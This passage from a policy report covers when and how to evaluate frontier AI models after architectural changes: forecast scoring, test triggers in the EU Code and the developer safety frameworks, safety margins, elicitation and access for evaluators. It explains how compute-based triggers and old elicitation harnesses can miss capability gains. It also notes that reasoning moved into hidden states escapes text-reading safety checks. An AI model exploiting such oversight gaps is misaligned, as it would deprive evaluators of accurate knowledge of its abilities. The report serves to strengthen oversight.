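| 6. Gain with written reasoning | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0144 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.174** | **0.107** |

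Evaluators should keep both scores so that a late revision can't hide a poor early forecast. Exaggerating won't improve their expected score, because if a statement has a true probability q and the evaluator reports p, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q.

The Brier score is a poor way to compare forecasts of rare events. If a large gain occurs, a forecast of 1% gets a penalty of 0.98 and a forecast of 0.1% gets 0.998, although the second forecaster thought the event ten times less likely. The logarithmic score, −ln p, where p is the probability given to the outcome that occurred, separates them better, with penalties of 4.6 and 6.9. Evaluators still need many forecasts to tell whether their 1% estimates are reasonable.

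Six statements about one model are too few to measure a forecaster's skill, especially when several depend on the same training runs. Evaluators should combine scores from many forecast sheets and check whether the 80% intervals contain the result about 80% of the time. If the developer cancels the project or never trains the ordinary models, the affected statements are void and should not count as false.

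## Deciding when to evaluate and how much margin to leave

The forecasts for the looped model only help if they change when evaluators test it or raise the alarm. Most current rules call for tests before a release, after a set period, or when a model already seems much more capable. A new architecture can bring a large gain before any of these tests is due.

### What triggers a test under current rules

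The European Union's rules come closest to naming architecture. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models should assess risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act.

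Developers who sign the Code run light tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points they choose. The Code's examples include time, training compute, stage of development and inference compute, but not architecture. Developers also run a full assessment before they put the model on the market, and repeat it if the model's capabilities change materially or new developments undermine the earlier tests.

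Elsewhere, the Code requires developers to tell the EU's AI Office about "novel architectures that materially improve the state of the art" in efficiency or capability. It also sets lighter duties for a model that is about as safe as one already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score at most slightly higher on relevant benchmarks and have no known architectural difference that could foreseeably add material risk. A changed architecture can therefore disqualify a model even if its scores are unchanged.

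However, developers don't have to submit the report describing the architecture until the model goes on the market, so the AI Office gets no warning from it of a capability gain during training or internal use. Developers must separately estimate when they will exceed the highest risk level any of their models has reached. An architectural forecast would be more useful in that estimate than in the report.

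Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, bases the timing of risk analyses on dates and judgements of capability. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. A new architecture or a rise in compute does not trigger an analysis by itself.

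One of the policy's danger thresholds refers to effective compute, which is raw training compute multiplied by gains in efficiency. Anthropic would cross it if automated research doubled the pace of AI progress. In the policy's example, effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, with compute and efficiency each contributing a factor of 3. Doubling the pace would fit two years of growth into one, for an 81-fold increase. A tenfold architectural gain on top of a normal year would exceed that, at 90-fold. But the threshold also requires that automation plausibly caused much of the speed-up, so an architecture that human researchers found would not count.

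Anthropic can cross this threshold based on a forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. That may have been late. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), an outside assessment by a nonprofit with access to Anthropic's private data, the models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold, although the catastrophic risk from them was low.

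OpenAI and Google DeepMind both began by tying tests to numerical increases in effective compute. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough, which would include a large architectural gain. The April 2025 version instead covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, along with updates that prove unexpectedly capable. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold rise in effective compute. The February 2025 version calls for regular tests, and for tests of models that may show an exceptional increase in capability. Both companies revise these documents, so newer versions may exist.

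| Framework | Does architecture trigger a test by name? | Does effective compute? | Does measured capability? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, July 2025 | No, but developers must report it and it can end lighter duties | No, though raw training compute is a suggested trigger | Yes | Before market release; usually every six months for the most capable models |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No | No | Yes | Every three to six months |
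| OpenAI, April 2025 | No | No | Yes | Before release |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | No | No | Yes | Regularly, with no fixed interval |

Raw compute is a poor substitute for effective compute. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports METR's finding that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A rule requiring tests at fixed steps of raw compute would have let nearly twice as much progress build up between tests.

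The AI Act has a similar weakness. According to the think tank interface, the Act initially identifies the models that need safety testing by a training compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A model whose architecture gives a tenfold gain could match an ordinary model at that threshold with only 10²⁴ operations, the budget of the looped model in the worked forecast. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, but it would first need some evidence that they were unusually capable.

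### How many testing intervals a gain crosses

Suppose a developer must test a model whenever effective compute has risen fourfold since the last test, as earlier versions of Anthropic's policy required. If raw compute rises by a factor r and a new architecture brings a compute-equivalent gain of g, the number of testing intervals crossed is

$$n=\frac{\log(r\,g)}{\log 4}$$

If g is 10 and raw compute stays the same, n is 1/0.602, or about 1.7. A developer who counts only raw compute would see no reason to test, although the model's effective compute is already 2.5 times the level at which a test was due. If the developer has also tripled raw compute since the last test, n is about 2.5.

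Most architectural changes fall far short of this. The central forecast for the looped model was a 1.1x gain, or 0.07 of an interval, and the top of its 80% range was 1.8x, or 0.4 of an interval. A 1.8x gain would matter mainly if the developer was already close to the next test. For example, a developer who planned to raise raw compute 2.5x without testing would, with that gain, raise effective compute 4.5x.

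If the gain grows with scale, a single estimate from small models will understate how many tests are due for larger ones. Suppose the gain is 10 when the new model uses 10²² operations, and doubles with every tenfold increase in its compute. The gain is then 40 at 10²⁴ operations and 80 at 10²⁵. Each doubling adds half an interval, which brings the total from 2.7 intervals at 10²⁴ operations to 3.2 at 10²⁵.

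A large gain can also cross several intervals within one training run, so the developer has to test checkpoints. The table assumes that the developer has tested an ordinary model trained with 10²⁴ operations and is now training the new architecture with the same number.

| | Constant gain of 10 | Growing gain, 40 by the end |
|---|---|---|
| New model matches the old one | 10% of the way through | 6% |
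| First test due | 40% | 17% |
| Second test due | not reached | 49% |
| Effective compute at the end, relative to the old model | 10 times | 40 times |

Later runs with the same architecture would also need more frequent tests. Because the gain grows with compute, every fourfold rise in raw compute multiplies effective compute by about 6. To keep the tests a factor of 4 apart in effective compute, the developer would have to test each time raw compute rises 2.9-fold.

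The percentages in the table are approximate, because a checkpoint usually performs somewhat worse than a finished model trained for the same number of steps. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which reduces the loss. They can correct for the difference by briefly training a copy of the checkpoint with a falling learning rate and testing that copy.

### How much margin to leave

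A safety margin is the gap between the level at which a test raises the alarm and the level at which the ability becomes dangerous. It has to cover everything that could happen before the next test. If a developer measures it in effective compute, the margin M should be at least

$$M=k\,g\,e$$

Here k is the rise in raw compute allowed between tests, g is a cautious estimate of any gain the schedule doesn't cover, and e allows for better prompts and tools that someone might discover after the test.

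Anthropic's first policy aimed for a sixfold margin. With tests at every fourfold rise in compute, that leaves a factor of only 1.5 for g and e together. An uncounted twofold architectural gain could therefore take a model from just below the alarm to beyond the dangerous level before the next test.

For the looped model, an evaluator might set g to 1.8 and e to 2. With k at 4, the margin would be 14.4. If that is too wide to be practical, the developer can test at every doubling of raw compute, which reduces the margin to 7.2.

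Such a margin is hard to establish in practice. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to show a sixfold margin, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It relied instead on observations and rough predictions, and considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. That reasoning is much weaker after a change of architecture. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that relevant capabilities could change suddenly with scale.

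The EU Code also requires a margin that allows for improvements after the test, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and how accurate similar assessments have been. The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin, so evaluators who have scored their earlier forecasts are much better placed to choose it.

A margin in compute does not protect against abilities that the old architecture lacked at every size. For those abilities, evaluators should test small versions of the new architecture and set the margin in test-score points. If a score of 60% is dangerous and forecasts are usually accurate to within 12 points, evaluators should set the alarm threshold at 48% or lower.

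### What to ask the developer for

An outside evaluator can do little of this without information that only the developer has. The most useful requests are:

1. The changed components, in enough detail to work out what they can represent. "A hybrid with Gated DeltaNet layers" is not enough, because it leaves out whether the update rule has the factor of two. The evaluator also needs to know what the model stores between tokens and how many passes it makes.
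2. Paired small-scale runs of the old and new architectures, with the data, the number of settings tried for each, and the results of every random seed, not only the best.
3. Losses at several scales, along with the fitted curves. With the raw losses, the evaluator can see whether the forecast depends on the assumed floor and can hold out the largest run as a check.
4. Failed ablations and abandoned runs. If removing a component made no difference, it probably didn't cause the gain. A developer who shares only the successes will also make the architecture look more reliable than it is.
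5. Early checkpoints from the large run, with access to the probabilities that the model gives to each token. Partial-credit metrics need those probabilities.

Developers usually have most of this already, because they need it to decide whether the new architecture is worth a large training run. If they haven't trained matched pairs, doing so takes only about 2% of the final model's compute in the looped example.

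The EU Code covers part of the list. Developers must give the AI Office a general description of the architecture and how it differs from their other models, and a detailed description on request. They must also report all results that matter for understanding the risks, explain how they tried to bring out the model's abilities, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The Code doesn't specifically require paired runs, scaling fits or failed ablations.

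### Elicitation for a new architecture

Elicitation means finding prompts, tools and training that bring out what a model can do. Evaluators usually develop these methods over several generations of similar models, so the methods suit the strengths and weaknesses of the old architecture. For example, a harness might split a long log into short pieces because earlier models lost track of long texts. The same harness would hide a new model's ability to follow the whole log. A harness that makes a looped model write down every step might also use up the token budget on steps the model could have done internally.

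In the long-text comparison, an evaluator who kept YaRN, the method used for the transformer, would have missed more than half of Olmo Hybrid's 14-point lead.

Evaluators sometimes leave out even familiar techniques. Anthropic's 2024 review found that some of its tests lacked chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N sampling, in which the model makes several attempts and the evaluator keeps the best. If a model solves a problem in 20% of independent attempts, it will solve it at least once in five attempts 67% of the time. The 67% figure is more relevant when a misuser could easily recognize a correct answer.

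The EU Code requires developers to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation that matches both the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Suggested measures include changing the amount of computation per answer, the tools, the prompts and the fine-tuning. For a new architecture, a state-of-the-art method may not exist yet, so evaluators need to set aside time to develop one.

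An evaluator with 40 working days might divide them like this:

| Task | Days |
|---|---|
| Run the existing setup unchanged on both models | 4 |
| Tune prompts, tools, token budgets and fine-tuning for the new model | 24 |
| Try the successful changes on the old model | 8 |
| Run the final tests on tasks that nobody used for tuning | 4 |

Without the third task, the evaluator could credit the architecture with a gain that came from a better prompt, which may help both models. The last task keeps the evaluator from overrating the best of many setups, which will look better than it really is on the test tasks used to choose it.

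The evaluator should also record the best score after each day of tuning. If it rose by 6 points over the last 8 days, tuning has probably not found the model's limit, and the evaluator should either keep tuning or leave a wider margin. The evaluator should also test the developer's preferred settings. If they score much higher than the evaluator's, the evaluator's methods still suit the old architecture better than the new one.

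If a new architecture moves reasoning from written text into hidden states, developers must revalidate every safety check that reads the text.

### False alarms, delay and trade secrets

Extra tests take time and money, and most will show nothing unusual. In the earlier example, only 9 of the 108 alarms from a small-scale test were real. If evaluators run a full evaluation only when a second, independent test also raises an alarm, they run 18 full evaluations instead of 108, but they miss about one more of the real gains.

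The second test therefore saves 90 evaluations but misses 0.9 more large gains. It's the better choice if missing a large gain does less harm than the cost of about 100 full evaluations. That may be true for general office skills, but it's probably false for help with biological weapons, especially if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, which nobody can recall afterwards. Evaluators should accept many more false alarms for abilities like that.

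Testing too often can also make the tests worse. Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations every three months. In 2024 the company finished one set three days late because its teams were still improving their elicitation, and it then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A long interval is risky if the architecture changes in the meantime, so it makes sense for developers to run light automated tests on every new architecture and at frequent checkpoints, and to keep the full evaluation for models that those tests flag or that are about to be released. The EU Code already separates light tests from full assessments in this way, so a signatory could add "change of architecture" to its list of trigger points.

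Delay matters most when an evaluation holds up a release. Small paired runs reduce that delay because they can take place months before the large model exists. If they show a gain near 1.1 and no new ability, the developer can keep to its normal schedule. A gain of 10 justifies a few weeks of extra testing, since the model could be more than a full testing interval ahead of anything the developer has assessed.

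Developers also have good reasons to keep architectural details private. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the company's decision to redact what was driving its faster progress. He argued that the information was commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

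The second argument is strongest for the changes that evaluators most need to know about. If a new architecture cuts the compute needed for a dangerous ability by a factor of ten, publishing the formula would help other developers build the same thing. That justifies limiting who sees the details, but it doesn't justify withholding them from evaluators. Anthropic's policy allows outside reviewers to see a nearly unredacted risk report and forbids them to disclose confidential details such as the model's architecture, cost or size. In METR's review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information.

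A developer could use a similar arrangement for an architectural change. The evaluator would see the formula, the paired runs and the failures, and would publish only the estimated gain, its uncertainty and the range of model sizes behind it. If publishing even the estimated gain reveals too much, because competitors would learn that a better design exists, the evaluator could publish only whether the new model had crossed a testing interval and whether the developer had run the tests that were due.
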